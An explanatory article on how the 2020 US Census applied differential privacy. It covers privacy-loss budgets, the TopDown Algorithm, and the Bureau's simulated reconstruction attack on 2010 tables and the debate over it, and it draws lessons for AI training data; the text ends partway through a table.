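# The 2020 US Census and differential privacy: what its record implies for AI training data

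## Census confidentiality and the meaning of differential privacy

The Constitution requires a count of everyone living in the United States every ten years. The Census Bureau conducts this count, called the decennial census, and records each resident's age, sex, race, Hispanic origin and relationship to the householder. It keeps the individual answers secret for 72 years but publishes statistics based on them in the meantime. For the 2020 census, it protected most of those statistics with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on what a release can reveal about any one person. The same mathematics can limit what an AI model reveals about the records in its training data.

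The census population totals for the fifty states determine how many seats each state holds in the House of Representatives. States and local governments then redraw their electoral districts using a second file, the redistricting data, which breaks down the population of every small area by race, Hispanic origin and voting age. The same counts can be used to check the new maps for racial discrimination under the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Demographers base later population estimates on the census, and many funding formulas use those estimates. According to *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023), census data guide the allocation of about $2.8 trillion.

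The Census Bureau publishes statistics for areas as small as the census block, which held 29 people on average in 2010. In *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing*, Abowd and Hawes (2022) count about 150 billion published statistics from the 2010 census, including zeros, and about 1.5 billion attributes in the underlying records, or roughly 100 statistics per attribute.

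### Title 13 and the older protections

Title 13 of the U.S. Code restricts what the Census Bureau may publish. Section 8 lets the Bureau supply tabulations only if they "do not disclose the information reported by, or on behalf of, any particular respondent". Section 9 bars the use of answers for anything but statistics, and bars any publication from which a reader could identify the data of a particular person or business. An employee who discloses such data faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $5,000, or both, under section 214, according to the Bureau's *Title 13* page. Neither section 8 nor section 9 defines how confident an outsider must be about a respondent's data before a publication breaks the law.

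The practice of protecting census responses is older than the statute. US marshals posted household returns in the town square until the census of 1850, and PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance in the 2020 Census* recounts that from 1930 the Bureau withheld certain tables for small areas, a method called suppression. In 1970 it suppressed tables that covered fewer than five households. Data users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau came to think that suppression protected people too weakly. The Bureau has also used coarsening, which means publishing less detail. The 2010 sample of individual records, for example, identified no area with fewer than 100,000 inhabitants. From 1990 the main protection was swapping, the exchange of records between similar households in different places. In 2000 and 2010 the Bureau was more likely to swap households that stood out on their block, and it paired each with a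 nearby household that had the same number of people and the same number of adults. Swapping therefore left a block's total and voting-age populations unchanged but could alter its other characteristics.

All these methods leave many exact figures in print, and those figures can be combined to work out others that were withheld. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, imagines a county with two towns, North Bend and South Bend, each with one brewery and one bottling firm. No table gives a figure for a single firm. The published tables show that the towns' beer businesses employ 14 and 13 people, that brewing employs 17 and bottling 10, and that the two publicly owned firms, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler, together employ 16. Adding North Bend's 14 to the 16 and subtracting the 10 in bottling gives 20, which is twice the number of employees at the North Bend brewery,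 so that brewery employs 10 people. Census tables can be combined in the same way. Each table is an equation about the residents of a block, and the tables share categories such as age, sex and race, so software can search for lists of residents that fit all of them at once. An attacker can then match such a list against a commercial file that includes names. The Bureau simulated this attack on its own 2010 tables and concluded that swapping no longer gave enough protection.

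### One noisy count

Differential privacy starts by comparing a dataset that includes a person's record with the same dataset after somebody else's record replaces it. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Jessie, a 52-year-old woman. The count of 52-year-old women is 523 with her census record and 522 with somebody else's in its place. If the Bureau publishes the exact count, what a reader learns depends on what the reader already knows, and no agency can list everything that every reader might know. For example, someone who knows about the other 522 women learns Jessie's age and sex for certain.

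The way round this is to make the publication random and to compare probabilities. Let M be a randomised procedure, D and D′ two datasets that differ in one person's data, and S any set of possible outputs. M satisfies differential privacy with privacy-loss budget ε if

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

for every such pair of datasets, either way round, and for every S. In the usual version D′ lacks one person's record altogether. The Bureau instead let D′ hold a different record in its place, because it had already published the exact national population, 331,449,281, and only the contents of each record remained to protect.

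A simple procedure that meets the condition adds a random whole number k, positive or negative, to the true count. The probability of each k is (1 − e^−ε)/(1 + e^−ε) × e^(−ε|k|), so large errors are rarer than small ones. With ε = 1, the procedure outputs 523 with probability 0.46 if Jessie's record is in the data and 0.17 if it is not. For 525, the probabilities are 0.063 and 0.023. Every possible output is e^1, or about 2.72, times as likely in one case as in the other.

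| ε | Largest probability ratio (e^ε) | Chance that the printed count is exact | Standard deviation of the noise | Ceiling for a suspicion that began at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 5% | 14 people | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 46% | 1.4 people | 2.7% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.99% | 0.01 people | 99.6% |

The last column assumes an attacker who knows every record but Jessie's and initially sees a 1% chance that she belongs in the count. Seeing the output can multiply the attacker's odds, 1 to 99, by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 the attacker remains doubtful, but at ε = 10 the attacker can become nearly certain that she belongs. Abowd and Hawes explain that a test for the presence of one person's record can succeed with probability at most e^ε times its false alarm rate. A test with 5% false alarms therefore detects the record at most 13.6% of the time when ε = 1. When ε = 10, the formula gives a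 number far above 100%, so it places no limit on the test's success.

These are upper bounds. A single count with this kind of noise reaches them, but spreading a privacy budget of 10 over thousands of tables makes the attacker's job much harder. Kifer and colleagues note that ε can overstate the risk even from very powerful attackers. A large ε guarantees little protection, but it is not evidence that data has leaked.

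### The failure probability δ and the budget ρ

The inequality above allows no exceptions, and some useful kinds of noise, among them the familiar bell curve, cannot satisfy it. A looser version adds a small constant to the right-hand side:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A person's privacy loss is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of the output that actually appeared. *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Bun and Steinke, 2016) describes δ as, in essence, a limit on the chance that this loss exceeds ε. But δ does not limit how far the loss can exceed ε. Kifer and colleagues analyse a procedure that adds no noise and publishes m complete records drawn at random from n. It reveals everything about the few people whose records are drawn, yet it satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = m/n. In a country of 331 million, a δ of one in a million would permit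 the publication of 331 people's census forms. δ should therefore be far smaller than one divided by the number of records.

Bell-curve noise, also called Gaussian noise, has no such cliff: the larger the loss, the rarer it is. Bun and Steinke devised the budget ρ to measure this behaviour. Their condition limits a standard measure of the distance between the two output distributions, the Rényi divergence of order α, to at most ρα for every α above 1. Roughly speaking, the privacy loss then follows a bell curve with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. If one person can change a count by at most 1, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ costs ρ = 1/(2σ²). To get back to the other scale, choose a δ and compute

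ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ))

Noise with a standard deviation of one person gives ρ = 0.5. The formula then gives ε = 5.76 for δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 7.29 for δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Both values of ε describe the same procedure, so an ε converted from ρ means little without its δ.

### Adding up losses and reusing the output

Privacy losses add up, a property known as composition. If two releases draw their noise independently, the probability ratios multiply and their logarithms add, so releases with budgets ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined privacy loss of at most ε₁ + ε₂. Budgets in ρ also add, and summing them before converting to ε often gives a much smaller total. For example, a hundred counts, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 10, have a ρ of 0.005 each and 0.5 in total, which at δ = 10⁻⁶ converts to the ε of 5.76 above. Converting each count separately and then adding the results would give an ε of 53,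 with a δ a hundred times as large. The Bureau measured privacy loss in ρ for the TopDown Algorithm, the program that added noise to the 2020 redistricting counts. In *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) do not count the invariants, the figures that the Bureau chose to publish exactly, toward this loss.

Abowd and Hawes compare this bookkeeping to the invention of double-entry accounting, and the comparison has some merit. Suppression has no equivalent, and two sets of tables that are each safe alone can reveal the hidden cells once both are published. However, the budget covers only one person at a time. Bun and Steinke show that ρ grows by a factor of k² for a group of k people, so facts shared by all four members of a household get the weaker protection of a budget sixteen times as large.

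After the noise is added, anyone can round, combine or analyse the output without weakening the guarantee, provided they do not use the confidential data again. If an analyst applies a function f to the output, the final result is in any given set T exactly when the original output is in S, the set of outputs that f sends to T. The inequality already covers every S, so it also holds for T. *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (2024) lists this immunity to post-processing, along with composition and group privacy, among the properties of every differentially private procedure.

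Post-processing can still distort the numbers. Suppose a block has no residents of some group, and the Bureau adds noise with ε = 1, then changes every negative result to zero because a population cannot be negative. The errors no longer cancel, so the average published count is 0.43, and a thousand such cells gain about 425 nonexistent people in total. *Bias and Variance of Post-processing in Differential Privacy* (2020) studies distortions of this kind. Differential privacy already assumes that attackers know how the procedure works, so the agency can publish its code, and users who have the numbers from before the negatives were removed can allow for the noise. Swapping depended on secrecy, and the Bureau never disclosed the 2010 swap rate. Secrecy also hides mistakes. Kifer and colleagues recall that outside researchers found errors of up to 15% in statistics on people over 65, from the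 2000 census and two Bureau surveys, and traced them to faulty disclosure avoidance.

### What the definition does not promise

A software vendor might advertise that differential privacy makes it impossible to re-identify anyone in a database. NIST, the US standards agency, gives this as an example of the claims that buyers need help judging. Its official advice is in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). The definition of differential privacy provides a weaker guarantee than the vendor claims, and on some points it provides none.

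Differential privacy does not guarantee accuracy. A procedure that ignores the data and always prints zero has an ε of 0, which means perfect privacy. Differential privacy also does not guarantee that errors will fall evenly on different groups. The noise added in 2020 did not scale with population, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Protecting the Confidentiality of the 2020 Census Redistricting Data* (2021) warns that an area of 100 people is as likely to gain five people as an area of 10,000. Gaining five people is a 5% error in the smaller area and a 0.05% error in the larger one.

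Differential privacy also does not prevent inferences that would hold without a person's record. Dwork (2011) gives the example of Mary, a smoker whose insurance premiums rise after a study shows that smoking causes cancer. They rise whether or not Mary took part in the study. An older standard, which the statistician Tore Dalenius set out in the 1970s, would count this as a disclosure, since the study lets an insurer judge Mary more accurately. But no agency could meet that standard against every possible attacker, and an agency that tried would have to suppress the finding. Differential privacy limits only the difference that Mary's own record makes. This seems the right limit for a statistical agency, whose job is to publish general facts, though it may not reassure people in Mary's position. On a block where nearly everyone reports the same race, an outsider can guess a resident's race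 from the neighbours' answers, and differential privacy does not prevent this.

### Three senses in which a guarantee can survive

A differential privacy guarantee holds mathematically if the procedure ran as designed and the privacy accounting included every release. Faster computers and new outside data cannot break it. Whether the output is useful is a separate question that depends on the purpose. Noise that is negligible for a congressional district may make the figures for a village too inaccurate to use. Whether an agency may use differential privacy is up to legislators, judges and department heads. In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned noise from all new Census Bureau products. No mathematical result had been overturned, and, as Desfontaines points out in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, the Bureau's duty of confidentiality remained in force.

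AI training raises the same three issues, but in a different order of difficulty. When a developer trains a model with differential privacy, the finished model is the noisy output and anything done with it later is post-processing, so the mathematical guarantee covers even uses that nobody foresaw. Making the model useful for those purposes is harder. The Bureau knew that its redistricting file would be used to draw districts, tuned the noise for that purpose and checked the results against 2010 counts. The developer of a general-purpose model may know neither the users nor their questions. The census record can help show whether such a model stays accurate enough for those uses, for small groups as well as large ones, and whether the institutions affected by its errors will accept them.

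## How the 2020 census system added noise and restored consistency

The Census Bureau tabulated the 2020 redistricting data from artificial records that the TopDown Algorithm generated from the confidential census file. The algorithm first added noise to counts from the confidential file, which used up the privacy-loss budget. It then searched for whole, non-negative counts that fitted the noisy ones and added up correctly from the nation down to the block. Because this search was post-processing, it did not weaken the privacy guarantee, but it introduced a bias that the noise alone did not have.

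### The confidential file

According to *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* (2020), the Bureau began with households' answers and supplemented them with administrative records. It then corrected contradictions and filled in missing answers to produce the Census Edited File, in which every person has a complete record. The TopDown Algorithm protected the records in this file, so its guarantee does not directly cover the answers people gave, as *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) explains. If the Bureau used one man's answers to fill a gap in his neighbour's record, those answers affected two records, but the budget limits the privacy loss for only one.

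For the redistricting data, the algorithm needed only each person's block, race, Hispanic origin, voting age and type of residence. The census recognises 63 combinations of races, two categories of Hispanic origin, two of voting age and eight types of residence, which multiply to 2,016 types of person. The types of residence are ordinary households and seven kinds of group quarters, such as prisons, nursing homes and college dormitories. Counting each type of person in each of the 5,892,698 blocks that could have residents gives about 11.9 billion counts for 331 million people, so at least 97% of the counts are zero.

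### Why the algorithm began with the nation

A simpler program could add noise to every block and sum the blocks to get counties and states. Abowd and colleagues calculate the error this would produce if total population were the only statistic and the budget were ρ = 0.5. With the whole budget spent on blocks, each block's count gets noise with a standard deviation of one person, and the errors add up to a standard deviation of about 2,400 people in the national total. If six geographic levels share the budget equally, the standard deviation is 2.4 people at every level, from the block to the whole country.

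The Bureau's six levels were the nation, states, counties, tracts of roughly 4,000 people, block groups and blocks. Many places that matter to data users, including cities, school districts and American Indian reservations, do not match these units neatly, so their figures come from adding and subtracting units, each with its own noise. The Bureau therefore rearranged the hierarchy inside the program. In the 37 states with tribal areas, it processed those areas separately from the rest of the state. In every state, it regrouped blocks into custom block groups that followed town boundaries more closely and kept group quarters apart from ordinary housing.

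In a test on 2010 data with the final settings, the average error in total population was 1.9 people for tracts and 4.9 for blocks. It was 16 for the official block groups, because the program no longer measured them directly.

### Queries, noise and the production budget

At each level the algorithm took up to eleven sets of counts, known as queries. The smallest was a single number, the total population. The largest, the detailed query, had all 2,016 counts. Others included race alone (63 counts) and race by Hispanic origin (126).

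The algorithm added discrete Gaussian noise to each count. This noise follows a bell curve restricted to whole numbers, so the probability of adding k is proportional to e^(−k²/2σ²). Early versions used the noise from the Jessie example, whose probabilities fall more slowly, making very large errors more common. The Bureau switched to discrete Gaussian noise after tests showed it gave better accuracy at comparable privacy budgets.

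Replacing one person's record lowers one count in a query and raises another, so a query costs ρ = 1/σ², twice the price of a single count that changes by one. The production budget for the redistricting data was ρ = 2.63, of which 2.56 went to data on people and 0.07 to data on housing. If a level received a share c of the person budget, and a query received a share d of that level's part, the noise on each count had variance

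σ² = 1/(2.56 × c × d)

For example, the system allotted 10.9% of the person budget to counties and 76.3% of that share to total population, which gives the noise a standard deviation of 2.2 people. A bell curve with that standard deviation has an average error of 1.73 people, and the average error in the 2010 test was 1.75. The table shows the formula's results for all six levels.

| Level | Share of person budget | Part of it spent on total population | Noise on total population (standard deviation) | Noise on each detailed count (standard deviation) | Share of housing budget |
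|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | none (published exactly) | none | 4.4 | 0.5% |
| State | 35.1% | 92% (tribal areas and remainder) | 1.1 | 4.5 | 0.5% |
| County | 10.9% | 76% | 2.2 | 4.4 | 8.5% |
| Tract | 16.8% | 38% | 2.5 | 4.5 | 35.5% |
| Custom block group | 30.6% | 42% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 42.9% |
| Block | 4.0% | 0.1% | 89 | 3.2 | 12.1% |

Another 47% of the tracts' part went to race by Hispanic origin, as did 26% of the custom block groups' part. The only housing query counted occupied and vacant units. In the block row, the standard deviation of 89 people is larger than the population of most blocks. Adding up the 2,016 detailed counts instead would give a standard deviation of 142. The average block error of 4.9 was possible only because the next phase combined these measurements with the block group's total and ruled out negative numbers.

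### Estimation down the hierarchy

Noisy counts need correction before publication because they can be negative or fail to add up. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census* (2021) describes a hypothetical block with one child and nine adults. Adding noise changes the counts to −1 children, 10 adults and a total of 11.

The algorithm corrected such results one geographic level at a time, starting with the nation. It looked for the 2,016 non-negative numbers that were closest to all the noisy national counts, as measured by the sum of squared differences, with more weight on counts that had less noise. The numbers also had to agree with the figures that the Bureau published without noise. They could be fractions, so a second step moved each to a neighbouring whole number while preserving the required totals. Once the national table was final, the algorithm estimated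 all the states together, requiring them to sum to that table, then the counties within each state, and so on down to the blocks.

Both steps had problems in early versions. When the program fitted totals and details together, the totals were less accurate than they should have been, given how little noise they contained. The Bureau addressed this with multipass processing, which at most levels settled total population first and then fitted the details to it. Because of rounding, a larger privacy-loss budget unexpectedly made the results worse over part of the range. The fitting step often returned 0.999 where the answer should have been 1, and the rounding step then assigned large numbers of leftover fractions without regard to the totals they belonged to. The Bureau fixed this by making the rounding step keep broader counts close to their estimates too.

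In the last step, the algorithm turned its counts into a file with one record for each person and each housing unit. A count of three for some type of person in a block became three identical records. The algorithm processed people and housing separately, because the noise needed to protect facts about a whole household grows with the size of the household. As a result, a small block can have more occupied homes than residents in the published data.

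The Bureau's existing tabulation software required records as input and could not handle a negative or fractional number of people. Abowd and colleagues add that readers might find a published count of −1.3 people strange. They also call the errors caused by the requirement for records the hardest problem in building the system.

### How removing negative counts moves people

In a simple example, the algorithm has already fixed the combined population of ten blocks at 100. Nine are empty and the tenth has all 100 people. The algorithm adds +2 or −2 to each block's count with equal probability, so an empty block's noisy count is 2 or −2, which averages to zero. If the algorithm then changes every −2 to 0, an empty block ends with 2 or 0, an average of one person. The nine empty blocks together gain nine people on average, and because the total must stay at 100, the large block falls to an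 average of 91.

The TopDown Algorithm did better than this crude rule because it adjusted all the blocks together. Suppose five of the empty blocks have noisy counts of 2, four have −2, and the large block has 98. The least-squares solution sets the four negative blocks to zero and subtracts 1.33 people from each of the other six. Before rounding, the five empty blocks that had counts of 2 end with 0.67 people each, and the large block ends with 96.67. Across all combinations of noise, the large block loses an average of 1.6 people instead of nine. The bias is smaller but still in the same direction. A real block has 2,016 counts, nearly all of them zero.

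Abowd and colleagues ran the production settings on the 2010 census and found this pattern.

| Residents of the block in 2010 | Number of blocks | Median error | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 191,175 | +2 | 2.7 |
| 1 to 9 | 1,823,665 | +1 | 3.3 |
| 10 to 99 | 3,666,266 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 100 to 999 | 707,291 | −5 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 or more | 9,805 | −26 | 27.1 |

The empty blocks alone gained about 525,000 residents. The most racially mixed fifth of blocks lost 1.7 people each on average, while the least mixed two-fifths gained 1.6. Forcing counts to be non-negative would produce such a difference, because a block where nearly everyone belongs to one group has more empty categories to fill. Some of the difference may reflect block size, since a block with few residents can include fewer groups. Multipass processing removed most of the corresponding gap between tracts but left the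 gap between blocks unchanged, because the Bureau did not settle total population first for blocks.

The bias almost disappears for larger areas. The added error averaged 1.75 people per county, whereas two simulations of ordinary census mistakes, such as missed and double-counted residents, produced average county errors of 117 and 964. The same simulations produced average errors of 1.5 and 5.4 people per block, so the added error for blocks was about as large as the error already in the census.

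### The figures published exactly

The Bureau exempted three sets of figures from noise:

- the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico
- the number of housing units in each block
- the number of occupied group quarters of each type in each block

The Bureau did add noise to the numbers of people in those housing units and group quarters. Its policy committee exempted state populations because the Constitution bases seats in the House on an "actual Enumeration". Strictly, only the allocation of seats had to be free of noise, but the committee thought keeping state populations exact was the most transparent way to ensure this. It exempted the numbers of housing units and group quarters on each block for a practical reason. Late in each decade the Bureau must let state, local and tribal governments check its address list, and it publishes these numbers to help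 them, so the committee treated them as already public.

The privacy loss from publishing an exact figure has no limit. Someone who knew every other resident of Wyoming could work out from the state's exact population whether Jessie lived there, however small ρ was. *Randomness Concerns When Deploying Differential Privacy* concludes that the system is not differentially private from end to end, though it calls the system's weaker guarantee "precise and provable". The exact state totals seem harmless in practice because an attacker would have to know so much already. The housing counts are exact even for a block with a single house, but anyone could count the houses from the street. In 2010, swapping left far more figures exact.

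The exemptions also constrained the output. A block with no housing units and no group quarters could have no residents, and each occupied prison or dormitory had to contain at least one person. Each such rule made the estimation harder, and too many could have left it without a solution. This gave the Bureau a second reason to keep the list of exemptions short.

In another departure from the theory, staff compared the artificial records with the confidential file before publication to look for unacceptable errors. If they had rerun the program because of what they saw, that decision would have depended on confidential data in a way the privacy accounting did not cover. Staff flagged no such errors.

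### Why the published values of ε differ

In June 2021 the U.S. Census Bureau (2021) announced a total budget of ε = 19.61 for the redistricting data. It had converted the two parts of ρ to ε separately, at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and added the results, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. An appendix in the bureau's handbook instead adds the two parts first, which gives ρ = 2.63, and converts that sum to ε = 17.44.

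The formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)) gives a third value, 18.19. It is looser than the conversion behind the handbook's figure, so it yields a larger ε from the same ρ and δ. The Bureau's researchers appear to have used it in their technical paper, which converts an earlier setting of ρ = 1.095 to ε = 11.14, the same value the formula gives. The Bureau had publicly announced ε = 12.2 for that setting. The choice of conversion does not affect the published counts.

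### How the budget grew

The Bureau developed the algorithm on 2010 census records and released the results as demonstration data, which users could compare with the official 2010 figures. It did not tune the settings on the 2020 records, because the settings are public and tuning them that way would have leaked information about those records. The table uses the formula above for every budget stated in ρ.

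| Release | Budget in ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 and May 2020 | none (basic definition, δ = 0) | 6 |
| September and November 2020 | 0.1885 | 4.36 |
| April 2021, smaller budget | 0.1885 | 4.36 |
| April 2021, larger budget | 1.095 | 11.14 |
| Production, June 2021 | 2.63 | 18.19 |

The sources differ on the housing ε in the first row. Abowd and colleagues give an ε of 4 for people and 2 for housing, while the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) gives 4.0 and 0.5 for all four earlier releases.

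Users of the early releases found rural counties that had gained people and large urban counties that had lost them. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance and the 2020 Census* (2023) also lists large changes in the populations of reservations, poor figures for school districts, and places with children but no adults. The Bureau first changed the algorithm, adding multipass processing and rearranging the hierarchy, and kept the budget low. Once it judged that these changes had dealt with the distortions, it announced in its *New DAS Phase* newsletter that accuracy now depended on the budget and related settings.

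Over the next five months, the Census Bureau did more than 600 test runs to find the smallest budget that would meet an accuracy target for redistricting, and found that it was ρ = 1.095. But demographers also needed good figures for counties and tracts, which that target did not address. After 48 detailed public comments and advice from two advisory committees, the policy committee met for four and a half hours in total between June 3 and June 8, 2021, and set the budget at ρ = 2.63, fourteen times its November 2020 level. The committee mostly asked how little privacy loss would meet a given standard of usefulness, and did not start from a level of risk that it considered acceptable.

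Even as the total budget more than doubled, it became harder to tell which block within a block group a person lived on, because the Bureau had shifted budget from blocks to block groups, tracts and states. Blocks received 51% of the person budget in April 2021, or a ρ of 0.53, but only 4% in production, or 0.10. Further increases in the total would have done little to improve accuracy. In a later experiment, raising the person budget by another 10% reduced errors by roughly 3%.

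### What so large an ε promises

Steven Ruggles, a demographer at the University of Minnesota, had criticised earlier versions as inaccurate, but he objected that the final budget was too high to offer meaningful privacy. "The inventors of differential privacy regard such a high epsilon as pointless," he told reporters, according to WCNC. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) says more cautiously that the protection at such values is "harder to know".

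Taken alone, ε = 19.61 supports Ruggles, because it allows one output to be about 330 million times as likely with a person's real record as with a substitute. But ρ is a stricter guarantee than any single pair of ε and δ derived from it. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) calculated which ε under the basic definition would restrict an attacker's test as much as the published ρ does. They found 4.25 for a test with a 1% false alarm rate, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%.

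Under those values, an attacker who knows everything except one person's record could detect that record at most 70% of the time with a 1% false alarm rate, and at most 95% of the time with a 5% rate. An ε of 1 would lower the second limit to 13.6%. The guarantee is therefore meaningful, but weak against an attacker who knows this much.

It is also only an upper limit. With normally distributed noise at the same ρ of 2.63, an attacker could succeed at most 49% of the time with a 1% false alarm rate and 74% with a 5% rate. Whole-number noise should give similar results. In *A Sieve-Accelerated Quadrature Method for Exact Privacy Accounting*, Su, Su and Wang (2026) calculated the exact privacy loss for a later, more detailed 2020 census file with a budget of ρ = 4.9622. The Bureau could have given the same guarantee for that file with 15% to 25% less noise variance. That file adds its own privacy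 loss, so 2.63 is not the total for the whole census.

An attacker trying to learn a single fact about someone faces a tighter limit than the total ε suggests. The U.S. Census Bureau's handbook gives an ε of 10.08 for race, 10.04 for Hispanic origin, 7.57 for whether someone is of voting age, and 3.06 for which block within a block group they live in. A higher ε means weaker protection, so race, which the simulated attack on the 2010 tables tried to infer, has some of the weakest formal protection in the file.

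Even at this budget, the census guarantee rules out any test that sometimes identifies a person's record and never raises a false alarm. A guarantee stated as a single pair of ε and δ would permit such a test. A realistic attacker does not know everyone else's record, and the census guarantee gives no estimate of how many people such an attacker could identify.

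## Simulated attacks on published census tables

The Census Bureau replaced swapping after its own staff attacked the 2010 census tables and concluded that the protection had failed. The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim had already proved in 2003 that anyone who has enough accurate statistics about a confidential dataset can rebuild most of its records. In January 2010 the chair of the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board warned that swapping might not protect future censuses, because block populations kept shrinking. In North Dakota, 40% of blocks had only one household. The Bureau set up a team in 2015 to review its methods, and the team simulated the attacks between 2016 and 2019.

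### From tables to records

*A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of the experiment. The team used 34 of the 180 sets of tables from the 2010 census. These tables count the residents of each block by sex, age, race, Hispanic origin and various combinations of these, and the residents of each tract by single year of age. The team left out all tables about households, so it did not try to work out who lived with whom.

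Two of the block tables together give the exact number of males and females in each of 38 age groups, so the software only had to work out each person's race and Hispanic origin. One block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. Twelve were Black, four were White and none were Hispanic. The table of all residents shows one man aged 67 to 69, and so does the table of White residents, so he must be White. The same reasoning settles the other 15 records, and only one list of residents fits all the tables. Anyone who knows this man's name, address and age can use the tables to find the race on his census record.

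Abowd and colleagues also calculated how far two lists that fit the same tables could differ. For 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, there was only one possible list. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the reconstructed records could differ from the records behind the tables. An attacker can repeat this calculation with public data to find which blocks have only one possible list.

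These results apply to age groups, not exact ages, and to the records after swapping. With exact ages, only 46.6% of the reconstructed records matched a record in the confidential census file, compared with 91.9% with age groups. Swapping also made a real difference on blocks with fewer than ten people, where 26% of the swapped records matched nobody who had actually answered from that block.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a "practically infinite" number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each assigns different identities. The tables do allow many reconstructions that differ in the exact ages of people over 21. But for the 97 million people on blocks with a single list, every reconstruction has the same sex, age group, race and Hispanic origin.

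### From records to names

The reconstructed records had no names, so the team matched them against files it had bought from commercial vendors around 2010. For each record, the software looked for someone of the same sex and age on the same block, then added the reconstructed race and Hispanic origin to that person's name. The team counted a match as confirmed if the confidential census file listed the same person on that block with the same characteristics. It then repeated the test with names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census itself, to simulate an attacker with excellent outside data.

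John Abowd, then the Bureau's chief scientist, told a federal court in *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021) that the attack had correctly re-identified 52 million people, or 17% of the population. He had already given this figure in an Alabama filing, according to The Census Project's *Census Bureau Lead Researcher Tells Court Importance of Protecting Data* (2021). The later study, which matched on age groups when exact ages did not match, produced higher numbers.

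| Source of names and addresses | Account | Names matched | Confirmed | Share of matches confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial files | 2021 declaration | 138 million | 52 million | 38% |
| The census itself | 2021 declaration | 238 million | 179 million | 75% |
| Commercial files | Later study | 166 million | 68 million | 41% |
| The census itself | Later study | 268 million | 209 million | 78% |

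In the declaration, Abowd said that the attacker would have "a high degree of confidence" after minimal checking. That is hard to reconcile with the method being wrong 62% of the time with commercial data. He answered that the attacker could concentrate on small blocks, since block populations are public. On blocks with fewer than ten people, 72% of matches were correct with commercial data and 97% with census-quality data.

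Much of the error came from the commercial files. Only 37% of their usable records had the right person on the right block with the right sex and age group. Even an attacker with a full copy of the confidential answers would have been correct for only 49% of the names matched from these files. Better files would make the attack more successful, and Abowd and colleagues think such files were available by 2020.

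### How much chance explains

A count of correct matches includes those an attacker could have made by guessing. Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, tried to estimate how many that would be. They simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people whose ages and sexes they drew at random from the national distribution. They then drew new combinations of age and sex and searched for them on each block. On average, 52.6% of the searches found a match.

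Ruggles and Van Riper next assigned everyone on a block that block's most common race and Hispanic origin, which is correct for 77.8% of people. Multiplying this by the earlier rate gives 40.9%, the share of invented people who would match a real resident on all four characteristics. The Bureau had reported a rate for its reconstruction that was not much better, 46.48%. They concluded that the Bureau's experiment had not demonstrated a credible threat.

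The simulation checks whether a block has anyone who fits an invented description. Abowd and colleagues reply that this inflates the match rate, because one real person can match many invented ones. If a block has a single 40-year-old woman, every 40-year-old woman invented for that block counts as a match. In the Census Bureau's test, each real record could match only once.

The critics' own figures show that chance also fails to explain the results for small blocks. On blocks with fewer than ten people, random guesses of age and sex were right 2.6% of the time. The Bureau's reconstruction was right about 20% of the time, even though it also had to match race and Hispanic origin. Ruggles and Van Riper attributed most of its remaining errors to the five-year age groups in the main table, since a guess within such a group is right about one time in five. That seems correct, but an attacker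 who already knows a person's age does not need to get it from the tables.

The critics were largely right about the national totals, however. Abowd and colleagues tested a simple guesser that assigned everyone the most common race and Hispanic origin on their block. With commercial data, the guesser was correct for 76 million people, 8 million more than the reconstruction. With census-quality data, the reconstruction was correct for 209 million people, only 3 million more than the guesser. The figure of 52 million is therefore a poor measure of how much people lost by having their answers in the tables. Most of those 52 million people probably had the same race and Hispanic origin as most of their neighbours, so an attacker could have guessed correctly without their records.

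### People who differ from their neighbours

To isolate the effect of a person's own answers, an analyst has to compare what an attacker could infer with and without that person's record. Abowd and colleagues give the example of a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident. Without the Asian resident's record, an attacker guessing from the neighbours would wrongly infer that this resident is White. If the published tables lead an attacker to the correct answer, they must have revealed something from that person's record. A test of whether an AI model has memorised someone's data needs the same comparison.

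The team could not rerun the census without each of 309 million people in turn, so it looked at people who met three conditions: their race and Hispanic origin differed from the most common combination on their block, they were the only resident there of their sex and age group, and their block had a single possible reconstruction. About 44% of the population, or 135 million people, had a combination of sex and exact age that nobody else on their block shared, but only 3.36 million people met all three conditions.

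The table shows how often an attacker with census-quality names and ages could infer the race and Hispanic origin of these 3.36 million people. The last three rows show the same attack on 2010 data protected in other ways.

| Attacker's source for race and Hispanic origin | People matched | Correct | Share of matches correct |
|---|---|---|---|
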